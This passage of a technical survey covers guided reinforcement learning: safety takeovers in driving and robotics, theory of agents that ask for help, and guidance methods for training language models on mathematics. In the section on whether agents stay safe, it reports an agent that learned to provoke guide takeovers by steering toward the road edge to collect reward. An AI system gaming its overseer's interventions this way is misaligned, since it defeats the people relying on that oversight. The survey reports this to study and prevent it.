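TS2C's second condition, disagreement between networks, can also serve as the main trigger. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a car to cross junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. The learner controlled only acceleration and braking, and the guide was the simulator's traffic controller, which can see every vehicle.

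The critic in this method predicts a range of possible returns for each action and has several output heads trained on different subsets of the data. If the heads disagree, the learner lacks experience of the situation. If the lower predicted returns for its chosen action vary widely, the action is risky, even in a familiar situation. This can happen when a parked van hides the crossing road. The learner switches to the guide's actions when either measure is high compared with its recent values. It follows them for several steps, so that it experiences a whole manoeuvre, and can't switch to the guide again for a set period.

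| Setting | Success, dense traffic | Success, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 67% | 55% |
| One step of help, one-step wait | 67% | 53% |
| Five steps of help, five-step wait | 74% | 61% |
| Same, with help available for 75% of training instead of 50% | 64% | 47% |

These results come from tests on new junctions after training, with three training runs per setting. The gains over no guide are only about one standard deviation. The results suggest that whole manoeuvres are more useful than isolated corrections, and that too much help makes the learner dependent on the guide.

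Abouelazm and colleagues report no crash counts from the training period, so their results are not evidence of safer training. Some of the design choices would also be odd for a safety system. During the waiting period, the car gets no help even if it is about to hit something. The trigger is also relative, so if the threshold is the 90th percentile of recent values, roughly one step in ten exceeds it whether the car is driving dangerously or well. A learner that is confidently wrong may not trigger help at all, whereas EGPO's guide would still block its unusual action.

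### Learning from steps the guide controlled

Takeovers also complicate learning, especially for on-policy methods such as PPO. Suppose a walking robot starts to topple, and the guide saves it by stepping left. If training treats the step as the learner's own choice, and the outcome is better than the critic expected, the update makes the learner more likely to step left there. That change may help, but the update is a biased estimate of how the return depends on the learner's policy, because the guide would have stepped left whatever the learner's probabilities were.

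The usual correction for data collected by another policy weights each action by the learner's probability of choosing it divided by the guide's. Most emergency controllers are deterministic, so they have no probability density to divide by.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, found a simple way round this for guides that take over whenever the robot leaves a chosen safe region. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the starting state's probability, the action probabilities and the probabilities of each next state. Of these, only the learner's action probabilities depend on its parameters. When the logarithm of the product is differentiated, all the other factors disappear, including the guide's actions. This leaves

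∇J = E[G · Σ ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)],

where the sum covers only the steps that the learner controlled, and G is the return of the whole episode, including the guide's steps. If the learner stumbles and the guide fails to save it, the low return still counts against the actions that led to the stumble.

The proof requires a takeover rule that depends only on the state. EGPO's switch depends on the learner's proposed action and TS2C's on the learner's policy, so the proof covers neither. Both use off-policy learning, so they don't need this gradient. Daneshmand and colleagues also object to a common alternative, which stores the learner's intended action instead of the guide's. In the basic policy gradient, though, this should add noise but not bias. An action that was never executed has no effect on the return, so its contributions average to zero.

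In the full method, SafeExplorer, if the guide returns the robot to the safe region after k steps, the critic's target at the start of the rescue is γ^k times the critic's estimate for the state where the learner regains control. The learner also imitates the guide's actions, but only from successful rescues. The safe region, defined by the robot's height and tilt, starts small and grows during training.

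Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots with ten runs each. The guides were agents trained beforehand to stand and recover their balance. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have no guide and are designed to keep falls below a set limit. The table gives the average number of falls during training, and its last column adds the falls from training the guide.

| Robot | PPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SafeExplorer | With guide's training |
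|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two legs, moves in a plane) | 3,899 | 17 | 9 | 15 | 183 |
| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 838 | 3,586 | 866 | 18,589 |
| Go1 (model of a real four-legged robot) | 17,458 | 37,364 | 12,859 | 830 | 6,299 |

PPO fell 21 to 255 times as often as SafeExplorer, whose rewards matched or exceeded PPO's. On Ant, SafeExplorer's reward was 2,698, compared with 259 for PPO and 1,153 for CPO. When falls from training the guide are included, the reduction relative to PPO was 21-fold on HalfCheetah but only two- to threefold on the other tasks. An engineer who already has a recovery controller, or can train one in simulation, can reasonably ignore the falls from training the guide. Without one, CPO would be the safer choice on Ant, although it learns a much worse gait.

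The corrected gradient explains only part of the result, but it makes a large difference compared with treating the guide's actions as the learner's own. On Go1, removing the correction from one version of the method raised falls from 1,436 to 117,340 and lowered the reward from 4,641 to 193. PPO's updates depend on the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and this ratio grew extremely large for actions the learner would almost never choose. A milder uncorrected version, whose ratios shrink instead, earned more reward than SafeExplorer on both tasks tested, but fell 11 times as often on HalfCheetah and 3.4 times as often on Go1.

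On Ant, where about 9% of rescues ended in a fall, the corrected gradient alone was not enough. It led to about 50,000 falls and a reward of 222. The large improvement came when the learner also imitated successful rescues.

SafeExplorer also failed when the motors didn't carry out commands accurately. In a separate HalfCheetah test with a larger safe region, Daneshmand and colleagues added random noise to every action, including the guide's.

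| Standard deviation of noise | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 | 182 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 | 388 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 | 1,659 |

When the noise reached 0.20, it was about as large as the guide's corrections, so the guide could no longer steer the robot reliably. This would be a concern on a real robot with worn joints or delayed signals.

An incompetent emergency guide can be worse than none. On a fourth robot, a two-legged walker, Daneshmand and colleagues first tested each guide on 200 states from which the robot would almost always fall if left alone. A guide that prevented a fall in 97% of them reduced training falls from about 38,000 with PPO to 9,600, although the reward was a quarter lower. Guides that prevented a fall in 72% and 58% of them raised training falls to about 120,000 and 116,000, and the robot learned almost nothing.

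The trigger also mattered on the walker. In runs with an earlier definition of the safe region, 61% of falls came in episodes where the guide never took over. When the robot's legs collapsed, its measured distance from upright never exceeded about 0.55, and the safe region had already grown beyond that. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend that, before any training on the task begins, researchers measure how often a guide can save the robot from such states. This measurement requires few resources, and on the walker it predicted the number of training falls better than the guide's return in its own training did.

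## Does the agent stay safe once the guide is gone?

A guide that rescues the learner from every mistake can end up rewarding mistakes. Suppose a half-trained car reaches its destination in 40% of trips on its own, and the guide reaches it in 86%. If the learner proposes swerving off the road at every step, the guide overrides it every time and the car arrives in 86% of trips. The reward does not depend on who was driving, so the learner gets more reward by proposing swerves than by trying to drive properly. Without the guide, the same policy drives off the road within seconds.

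Peng and colleagues saw this happen with EGPO, in which the guide overrides actions it would rarely choose itself. When they trained without a limit on takeovers, the guide stepped in extremely often, and the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. In tests without the guide, the agent never reached its destination.

### Putting a limit on takeovers

Their remedy is to cap the expected discounted number of takeovers per episode at a limit C. A second critic, Q_C(s, a), estimates the takeovers still to come, just as the ordinary critic estimates rewards. The actor then maximises

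Q(s, a) − λ·Q_C(s, a),

so an action that provokes a rescue now has a cost. The weight λ has to be large enough to enforce the limit.

The standard rule raises λ by a small multiple η of the excess x, the number of takeovers above the limit. This tends to oscillate. λ keeps rising for as long as x is positive, so it peaks just as takeovers come down to the limit. The heavy weight pushes them far below it, λ slowly falls, and takeovers climb again. In a simple model, takeovers fall at a rate proportional to the gap between λ and the level λ* that would hold them steady:

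dx/dt = −a·(λ − λ*), dλ/dt = η·x.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²x/dt² = −aη·x, which describes a spring without friction. It swings forever.

Peng and colleagues therefore update λ by PID control, which uses the current excess and its rate of change as well as the accumulated excess:

λ = K_p·x + K_i·∫x dt + K_d·dx/dt.

In the simple model, the first term adds friction, −aK_p·dx/dt, to the spring equation. The last term lowers λ while takeovers are falling fast.

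The table shows how the learners performed without the guide on scenes they had not trained on. Each collision adds 1 to the cost.

| Policy | Success rate | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| The guide itself | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| EGPO without PID control | 67% | 0.59 |
| EGPO without a takeover limit | 0% | 1.00 |
| EGPO without any driving reward | 79% | 0.43 |
| SAC-Lagrangian (no guide) | 65% | 2.21 |
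| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |

The learner did about as well as its guide with fewer than half the collisions, but one collision every two trips is still a lot. The cloned policy had the lowest cost, partly because it averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for EGPO.

The version without reward learned only from takeovers and still succeeded in 79% of trips. Takeovers therefore teach the agent most of what the guide knows about driving. They probably teach it the guide's faults too, because the limit discourages any action the guide would rarely choose, even a good one.

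### Withdrawing the guide as the learner becomes safer

EGPO penalises the learner for takeovers but keeps the rule that triggers them, whereas the lane-changing method in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* changes it. At each step, the car incurs a cost between 0 and 1 if it is less than 1.2 seconds from another vehicle. At 20 metres per second with a 12-metre gap, the car is 0.6 seconds away, so the cost is 0.5. If the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the guide takes over for the rest of the episode.

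After every 4,000 steps, the threshold changes by

0.5·(r* − r),

where r is the share of recent steps that the guide controlled and r* is a reference rate. A rate of 0.05 worked best of the four tested. If the guide drove 45% of the time, τ falls by 0.2 and the guide steps in earlier. If it drove 1% of the time, τ rises by 0.02 and the learner gets more freedom.

The table gives the percentage of simulated test episodes that ended in a crash after training.

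| Method | Light traffic | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive threshold | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Fixed takeover rule | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| EGPO | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian (no guide) | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With the fixed rule, the learner crashed more often than one trained without a guide, which suggests it had come to depend on the takeovers. With the adaptive threshold, it matched the guide's crash rate of 1% in medium traffic and earned more reward, 47 against 30. In a test with recorded traffic from a US highway, however, its crash rate was 9%, compared with 11% for EGPO and 15% for PPO-Lagrangian. This test is harsher than the simulated one because recorded cars don't brake for the learner.

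The threshold rule can also reinforce itself. A higher τ makes takeovers rarer even if the learner drives no better, and the lower takeover rate then raises τ again. If the car habitually follows others at a cost of 0.4, the guide stops reacting to this once τ passes 0.4. A separate penalty for short gaps in the learner's training discourages this habit, but a falling takeover rate alone is weak evidence of safety. Because the guide keeps control until the episode ends, the learner also never practises recovering from dangerous situations.

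### Why performance drops at handover

Withdrawing the guide can disrupt the learner even when it is done gradually. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025) trained agents to defend a simulated computer network, with guidance from an agent trained beforehand for 100 episodes. One technique, action masking, uses a factor c to scale down the learner's probability of choosing any action the guide does not recommend. They started with c = 0, which leaves only the recommended action, and raised it by 0.25 at each training interval until the mask had no effect.

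The average reward began at about 50 and fell to about 40 as the mask faded. Most of the guide's influence disappears in the first step of the schedule, when c rises from 0 to 0.25. If the learner gives ten actions equal probability, it takes the recommended action every time with c = 0, 31% of the time with c = 0.25 (0.1/(0.1 + 0.9·0.25)), and 18% of the time with c = 0.5. A schedule that lowered the probability of the recommended action evenly would probably give the learner more time to adapt.

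Tholl and colleagues also tried a looser mask, which allowed any action on the computer targeted by the guide's recommendation. With this mask, the agent started with lower rewards but lost less at handover. They report no comparable drop with an imitation term, whether they faded it out or removed it at once. An imitation term changes the agent's own policy, so removing it does not suddenly change the agent's actions.

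### People taking over on real robots

When a person takes over a robot arm, HIL-SERL, a 2025 training system, stores the person's steps both in a buffer of all experience and in a second buffer that starts with recorded demonstrations. The learner trains on a mixture of the two, so corrections usually make up a larger share of its training samples than of all experience.

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses takeovers as the only feedback for a self-driving vehicle. When the driver intervenes, the system stores both the driver's action and the one it replaced. Training pushes the critic's estimate towards +1 for the driver's action and −1 for the learner's. Steps without a takeover have no label and no reward, so the critic's target for them is γ·Q(s′, a′) (leaving out the bonus for randomness). If γ is 0.99 and the learner's next action is one the driver overrode,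 the current action gets a value of −0.99. Ten steps before the override, the value is about −0.90.

A takeover lowers the value of everything that led to it, so the agent has no incentive to provoke a rescue. The method also assumes that the driver is right. RLIF, a 2024 method, relaxes this assumption by giving a negative reward when a takeover begins and letting the agent learn what to do instead through reinforcement learning. The person then has to recognise trouble but need not know the best way out of it.

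Li and colleagues expect the driver to control the vehicle for much of early training and to intervene less as the learner improves. Until the learner improves, somebody has to watch constantly, which limits how many robots one person can train.

### Handing the decision to a learned module

Two systems from 2026 pass much of this work to software. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train a module to notice when a robot arm has stopped making progress. It estimates the value V of the current situation, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at success, and computes

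R = (1 − V)·Σ γ_r^i·(ε − ΔV_i).

Here ΔV_i is the change in value i steps ago, ε is the progress expected per step, and γ_r gives older steps less weight. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the window covers five equally weighted steps. An arm stuck at a value of 0.3 has a risk of 0.7·0.1 = 0.07, while one that pauses at 0.9 has a risk of 0.01, so a brief pause near the end is less likely to trigger a takeover. When the risk is high enough, the module finds a similar failure in its memory of earlier interventions and steers the arm towards a good state that followed that failure.

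Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns the takeover rule during training. A scheduler chooses between the learner, a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program that combines movements and gripper commands. The scheduler is penalised for each call to the controller or the program, and for the time spent on any choice. Because these helpers are reliable, it could still keep choosing them after the learner has improved. To prevent this, the system regularly makes the learner act alone for a set number of steps. These periods get longer if the learner makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying, several times in a row.

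Both groups tested on five real manipulation tasks, though not the same five.

| Study | Method | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

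UniIntervene had a higher success rate only in the first study, but it reduced human effort in both. Human effort is hard to compare across studies, though. HIL-SERL succeeded at wiping a whiteboard 85% of the time in both studies, but people controlled 30.5% of the steps in one and 63.1% in the other.

Despite the 0.8% figure for UniIntervene++, some form of help controlled the arm for 56% of steps, nearly all of it from the controller and the program. When Lin and colleagues removed the program, success fell to zero on both tasks they checked. Choosing between the three at random, with fixed probabilities, gave 75% and 80% success, compared with 88% and 85% for the learned scheduler. Much of the saving therefore comes from having a good automatic guide, and less from knowing when to call it. A person also has to stay on hand to stop the arm, and the table does not include that attention.

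The handover itself went well on the task they tracked, moving a ring. The learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% over training, and its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%.

### How often must an agent keep asking?

An agent could avoid a final handover by keeping access to its guide and asking for help less and less often. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this is safe. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and either acts on its own or asks the guide and takes the guide's action. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe at that step. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, and the regret is the guide's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes μ and learns only from the guide's answers.

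The aim is for both the regret and the fraction of steps with a question to approach zero as T grows. This requires some way to apply an answer to new situations. The researchers assume that the guide's action for a similar input x′ is almost as safe as its action for x:

|μ(x, π_g(x)) − μ(x, π_g(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

This assumption is not enough. In the paper's counterexample, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into f equal sections. A separate coin flip for each section determines which of two actions is safe there, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The other action's risk rises from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) in the middle, averaging L/(4f).

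With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 90% of the sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. It makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the guide always survives. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the number of sections, f, can always grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T, and the agent's regret then approaches 1.

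The way out is to limit how complicated the guide's policy can be. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the guide's, and Plaut and colleagues prove that both quantities can vanish under either of two conditions:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. For rules of the form "brake if the gap is below some threshold", it is 1.
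- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, and the inputs can be anything. This dimension is the number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence of inputs can force on the best possible learner. For the braking rules it is infinite, because each new gap can fall in the middle of the range that is still undecided.

They show that a finite VC dimension is enough for some classes when the inputs can be anything, but leave open whether it is enough for every class.

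Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the guide's answers, and draws a policy to follow. It asks the guide questions at random times to keep learning. It also asks whenever the guide has not yet given the proposed action for any input within distance ρ of the current one. So when the agent acts without asking, the guide has already given that action for a nearby input, and by the assumption a mistake adds at most L·ρ to the risk. The regret is at most the number of mistakes times L·ρ.

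For one-dimensional inputs, the number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/3) and ρ shrinks as T^(−2/3), so the regret shrinks as T^(−1/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 100 mistakes of at most 0.0001 each, for a regret of 0.01. The agent asks about T^(5/6) questions, or 100,000. With ten dimensions, the same formulas give a regret of 0.52 and 720,000 questions. The guarantee therefore has little practical use for an agent that works from camera images, unless a much simpler description of the scene satisfies the assumption.

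In this first result, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. It defines regret as the guide's total reward minus the agent's, with both starting from the same state. Some earlier work instead judged the agent only on the states it reached, so a robot at the bottom of a stairwell would have no regret as long as it did the best it could there.

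The proof reuses the earlier guarantee, which holds for every μ that satisfies the assumption because the agent never observes μ. Some of these μ describe where actions lead, so an agent that avoids catastrophe under all of them must also reach states similar to the guide's. In those states, it seldom chooses differently from the guide. Average regret and the rate of asking therefore both approach zero. For n dimensions, the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), or about 32,000 in a million steps for one dimension and 530,000 for ten.

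Both theorems compare the agent with its guide, so an agent with a dangerous guide may become just as dangerous. The agent also cannot surpass the guide, because it does not learn from reward. Plaut and colleagues point to a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent can approach the best possible reward if the guide takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires finitely many states and possible environments.

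### If there is nobody left to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no guide. At each step, the agent can do nothing and receive 0, or follow a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can cause a huge loss. The policy works well for familiar inputs, and its average reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

If every input over T steps is at a distance T from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. With T = 1,000 and L = 1, an agent that acts even once may lose 999, while one that never acts may miss a reward of 1 at each of the 1,000 steps.

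Caution can work when the inputs come from a fixed distribution. Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only in a trusted region around familiar inputs, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm. Its average regret approaches zero, but the guarantee again weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. It also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is reasonable for a robot arm above a table but not for a car in the fast lane.

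## Do the same trade-offs appear in training language models?

A language model is also a policy. The state is the question plus everything written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete answer. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The reward comes only at the end, perhaps after thousands of tokens, much as the robot gets its single point only after crossing the room.

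Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The learner writes several answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer i depends on how its reward R_i compares with the group's:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R).

Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. Suppose the learner writes eight answers and one is right. The mean is 0.125, so before the division the right answer scores 0.875 and each wrong one −0.125. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the learner gets no signal from the reward.

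A learner that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts gets at least one success in 0.8% of groups of eight attempts, and in 6% of groups of 64. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained on 1,000 problems that one model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. On such problems, a guide helps if it adds even one success to the group.

### Adding a stronger model's solution

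*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that replaces one of the eight answers with a solution written beforehand by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY discards the guide's wrong solutions, so the guide's answer always earns a reward of 1. That answer has an advantage of 0.875 when the learner's seven answers all fail, but only 0.125 when six of them succeed. The guide's influence on each problem therefore shrinks as the learner gets better at that problem, without a schedule.

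The learner did not write these tokens, so the update weights them by the usual ratio of the learner's probability to the guide's. Recorded solutions rarely come with probabilities, so Yan and colleagues set the guide's to 1. The weight is then just the learner's own probability, x. As a result, training mostly reinforces tokens the learner already finds plausible and neglects the unfamiliar ones, which probably have the most to teach it. The remedy is to replace x with

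f(x) = x/(x + 0.1).

The table shows how strongly an update with an advantage of 1 raises the network's score for the guide's token. The strength is x(1 − x) with the plain weight, 0.1·x(1 − x)/(x + 0.1)² with the new weight, and 1 − x under ordinary imitation.

| Learner's probability of the token | Plain weight | New weight | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.99 |
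| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.1 |

With the new weight, a token at 1% gets a slightly stronger push than one at 50%. Very unlikely tokens still get little.

On six mathematics tests, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 45.5 after training on reward alone. Adding the guide's solutions with the plain weight gave 44.4, so this guidance did not help. The new weight raised the score to 47.8, and removing GRPO's usual limit on the size of an update raised it to 50.1. Adding an ordinary imitation term to the reinforcement learning gave only 40.1. The constant 0.1 was the best of five values between 0.05 and 0.5, and scores dropped noticeably on either side, so the constant still needs tuning. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and harder problems, rewards fell to zero without guidance but rose steadily with it.

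### Copying first, then learning from reward

LUFFY also seemed to beat copying the guide's solutions first and then learning from reward, which scored 48.2. But Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that a software bug had weakened the copying stage. The training library split each batch into parts to save memory, but only the first part affected the update. A second, less harmful bug gave tokens the wrong weights. Several later methods that mix guidance with reinforcement learning relied on the same faulty comparison.

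| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Copying, then reward | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, repeated by Limozin and colleagues | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| Best of five mixed methods | 53.2 | 21.5 |

These scores are averages over six mathematics tests for Qwen and five for Llama. The repeats of LUFFY used one run each, but the gaps are much larger than the variation between runs of the corrected method. With the reward stage cut from 500 steps to 50, Qwen still scored 55.6, and training used a little over half as much computation as LUFFY. On three tests outside mathematics, one mixed method scored 62.5, compared with 59.9 for copying followed by reward.

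Copying first probably works so well here because GRPO has no untrained critic to spoil the copied policy and compares rewards that the learner itself received. After copying, Llama started the reward stage with about 60% of its answers correct, so many groups contained both successes and failures. With LUFFY, Llama's training reward stayed largely flat. Limozin and colleagues note that mixing in the guide's solutions after a proper copying stage might still help, but none of the methods they examined was tested that way.

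### Starting partway through a solution

The copying stage in those experiments used about 46,000 solutions, while Setlur and colleagues had only 1,000, one for each of their hard problems. They got each solution by sampling from the model until it succeeded. Copying so few made the learner's choices nearly deterministic and left it little room to explore.

They used the solutions for a roll-in instead. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, added the part before each cut to the question, and let the learner write the rest. They also trained on the original questions, and never rewarded the learner for tokens taken from the solutions. This method reached the same training reward as copying followed by reinforcement learning with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. It also did better on a competition test not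 used in training.

Training on the borrowed openings alone also improved answers to questions without an opening, although very long openings took more training to have this effect. The learner could also abandon a poor approach in the opening. At first, about 90% of its attempts on one problem followed the opening in using the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and under 2% used Dirichlet's theorem. During training, it gradually used the Erdős–Gallai theorem less and Dirichlet's theorem more.

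### Showing the guide's actions only when needed

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, trained agents that answer questions by searching the web. Their guide is a list of actions that lead to the answer, such as searches and page visits, without the reasoning behind them. The list goes into the prompt as a suggested plan, which the learner is free to ignore. Training on each question works as follows:

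1. The learner makes a group of attempts without the list.
2. If all of them fail, a binary search finds the shortest opening part of the list that leads to a success. A list of 16 actions takes about four trials.
3. The learner trains on the attempts, including the guided ones, as a policy that has no list. Each guided token gets a weight equal to its probability without the list divided by its probability with it.

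The search assumes that showing more of the list never makes success less likely. Longer lists also make the weights in step 3 more erratic, because the guided attempts become less like what the learner would write on its own.

The table gives success rates for a model with 4 billion parameters on two sets of web-search questions, GAIA and WebWalkerQA.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|
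| Reward only | 25.2% | 12.1% |
| Full method | 35.9% | 39.9% |
| Without the search for the shortest list | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Without waiting for a group to fail | 24.3% | 23.8% |
| Without the weights in step 3 | 22.3% | 21.8% |

On GAIA, guiding the learner when it did not need help cancelled the whole benefit. The full method did about as well overall as copying followed by reinforcement learning. Inserting 10% irrelevant actions into the list made little difference. With 20%, the GAIA score fell to 29.1%, still above the score from training on reward alone. However, an irrelevant search only wastes a step, which is less harmful than advice that leads to a wrong answer.

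*MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) also found that loose guidance worked better than strict guidance. Its learners solve mathematics problems with software tools. When rewarded only for the final answer, the learner stopped using the tools. When it was also rewarded for matching the guide's sequence of calls, its invalid calls kept increasing. MENTOR rewards the learner for using the same set of tools as the guide, in any order, and for making only valid calls. With a 7-billion-parameter learner, this method scored 28.6 on average, compared with 26.6 for strict matching and 26.1 for the answer alone. As with other agreement bonuses, a learner that finds a solution with fewer tools than the guide loses some reward.

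### Fading out an imitation term

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, use a guide that can be queried. As in DAgger, the learner writes the text and the guide gives its preferred next token at every position. The imitation term is the negative log of the learner's probability of that token, and the term's weight falls to zero during training.

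Many earlier methods instead penalised the learner for writing tokens to which the guide gave a low probability. If the learner gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the guide gives it one in a million, the penalty is ln(500,000) ≈ 13. If the guide gave the token a probability of 1, the learner would gain only ln 2 ≈ 0.7. The penalty also does not indicate what to write instead. These methods worked when the guide and learner came from the same model family. With a guide from another family, a learner trained only on such penalties scored 25.7 on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.4 for a learner trained on reward alone.

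Liu and colleagues compared four schedules for their own imitation term:

| Starting weight | When it reaches zero | Effect on training reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Step 200 | Low early in training |
| 0.002 | Never | Competitive at first, then an early plateau |
| 0.002 | The last step | Lower than with the schedule below |
| 0.002 | Step 200 | Highest |

The best schedule also gave the least total guidance. This agrees with the kickstarting experiments in games, where larger totals led to lower final scores. The heavy starting weight did more immediate harm than in those games, perhaps because strong imitation can disrupt the useful behaviour a pretrained model already has.

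The best schedule raised the average test score modestly, from 44.1 with a constant weight to 45.6. The main comparison does not include copying followed by reinforcement learning, which scored 57.0 on the same tests in experiments by Limozin and colleagues, who used a different guide.

### Recovering from misleading text

A reasoning model continues from whatever text it receives, even if the text contains a mistake. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, train models to recover from such mistakes. They take a problem that the model solves reliably, cut one of its correct solutions partway through, and replace the next 10% or so with a plausible but wrong passage. The same model writes that passage and earns a reward if the final answer is then wrong. As the model gets harder to fool, the passages have to become more deceptive.

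At first the learner almost never recovers, so most groups receive only zero rewards. Li and colleagues therefore show the model both the correct and the corrupted passage and ask it to write a short repair. They then use an imitation term to train the learner to produce that repair from the corrupted text alone. The table gives success rates on school mathematics problems after GPT-5 corrupted the reasoning. GPT-5 was not used in training this version.

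| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 14.7% |
| Reward only | 34.4% | 44.4% |
| Reward and GPT-5's repairs | 52.7% | 66.9% |
| Reward and the model's own repairs | 95.6% | 98.7% |

The stronger model was the worse guide. Li and colleagues argue that the learner gains more from an update when it already finds the repair fairly likely. Their derivation assumes that likely and unlikely repairs produce gradients of similar size, which is doubtful because ordinary imitation produces the largest gradients on unlikely tokens. The experimental result is more convincing. It seems to conflict with LUFFY, which gives unfamiliar tokens extra weight, but Li and colleagues' learners could already solve the problems and only needed to return to a method they knew.

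A small navigation experiment shows this more directly. Li and colleagues first trained an agent to follow a route through a grid maze, then moved its starting point to a misleading corridor, from which it had to backtrack through a narrow junction to rejoin the route. With reward alone, the agent explored for a long time and often kept wandering after it had found the route again. In the guided version, whenever the agent got back to the route, it stored the moves that had brought it there and was trained to imitate them. It learned to recover much sooner and could still reach the goal from its original starting point.

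These experiments put the misleading text in the problem and use good repairs for the imitation term, so they don't show what would happen if the guide itself kept recommending bad reasoning.

### Where the comparison with control breaks down

In both settings, rewards are sparse, so the main obstacle is achieving a first success, and guidance that continues too long can hold the learner back. But a language model begins with broad abilities from pretraining, and it can sometimes produce its own guidance, as in the experiments with borrowed openings and self-written repairs. It also has more existing abilities that training could damage. In the web-search experiments, a model that had copied a guide scored 77.8 on a test of following instructions, compared with 81.3 for one trained on reward alone.

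Text also makes it easier to restart partway through a task, because a program can put the learner at any point in a saved solution, whereas a robot has to get there physically or in a simulator. However, tokens have no natural distance between them, so changing "plus" to "minus" is not a small correction. The perturbation bound Φ therefore has no direct equivalent, and designers limit changes in probability instead.

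With a reward only at the end and no critic, GRPO cannot identify which step of an answer was wrong. Methods that compare the guide's and learner's estimated values in each state would need an extra network. However, designers can use the check on the final answer to discard wrong solutions before training, as Yan and colleagues did. This filtering removes many bad guides, but a solution can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Filtering would also remove useful guides that never succeed, like the controller on the frozen lake.

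### What the safety measurements cover

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem harms nobody during training, so safety here mostly concerns what the finished model does. The main tests of LUFFY and of Liu and colleagues' method cover mathematics, science and general knowledge. *D^2-OPD* (2026), on a related method, acknowledges that a guide can pass on biased or harmful outputs and that the paper's mathematics tests don't check for this.

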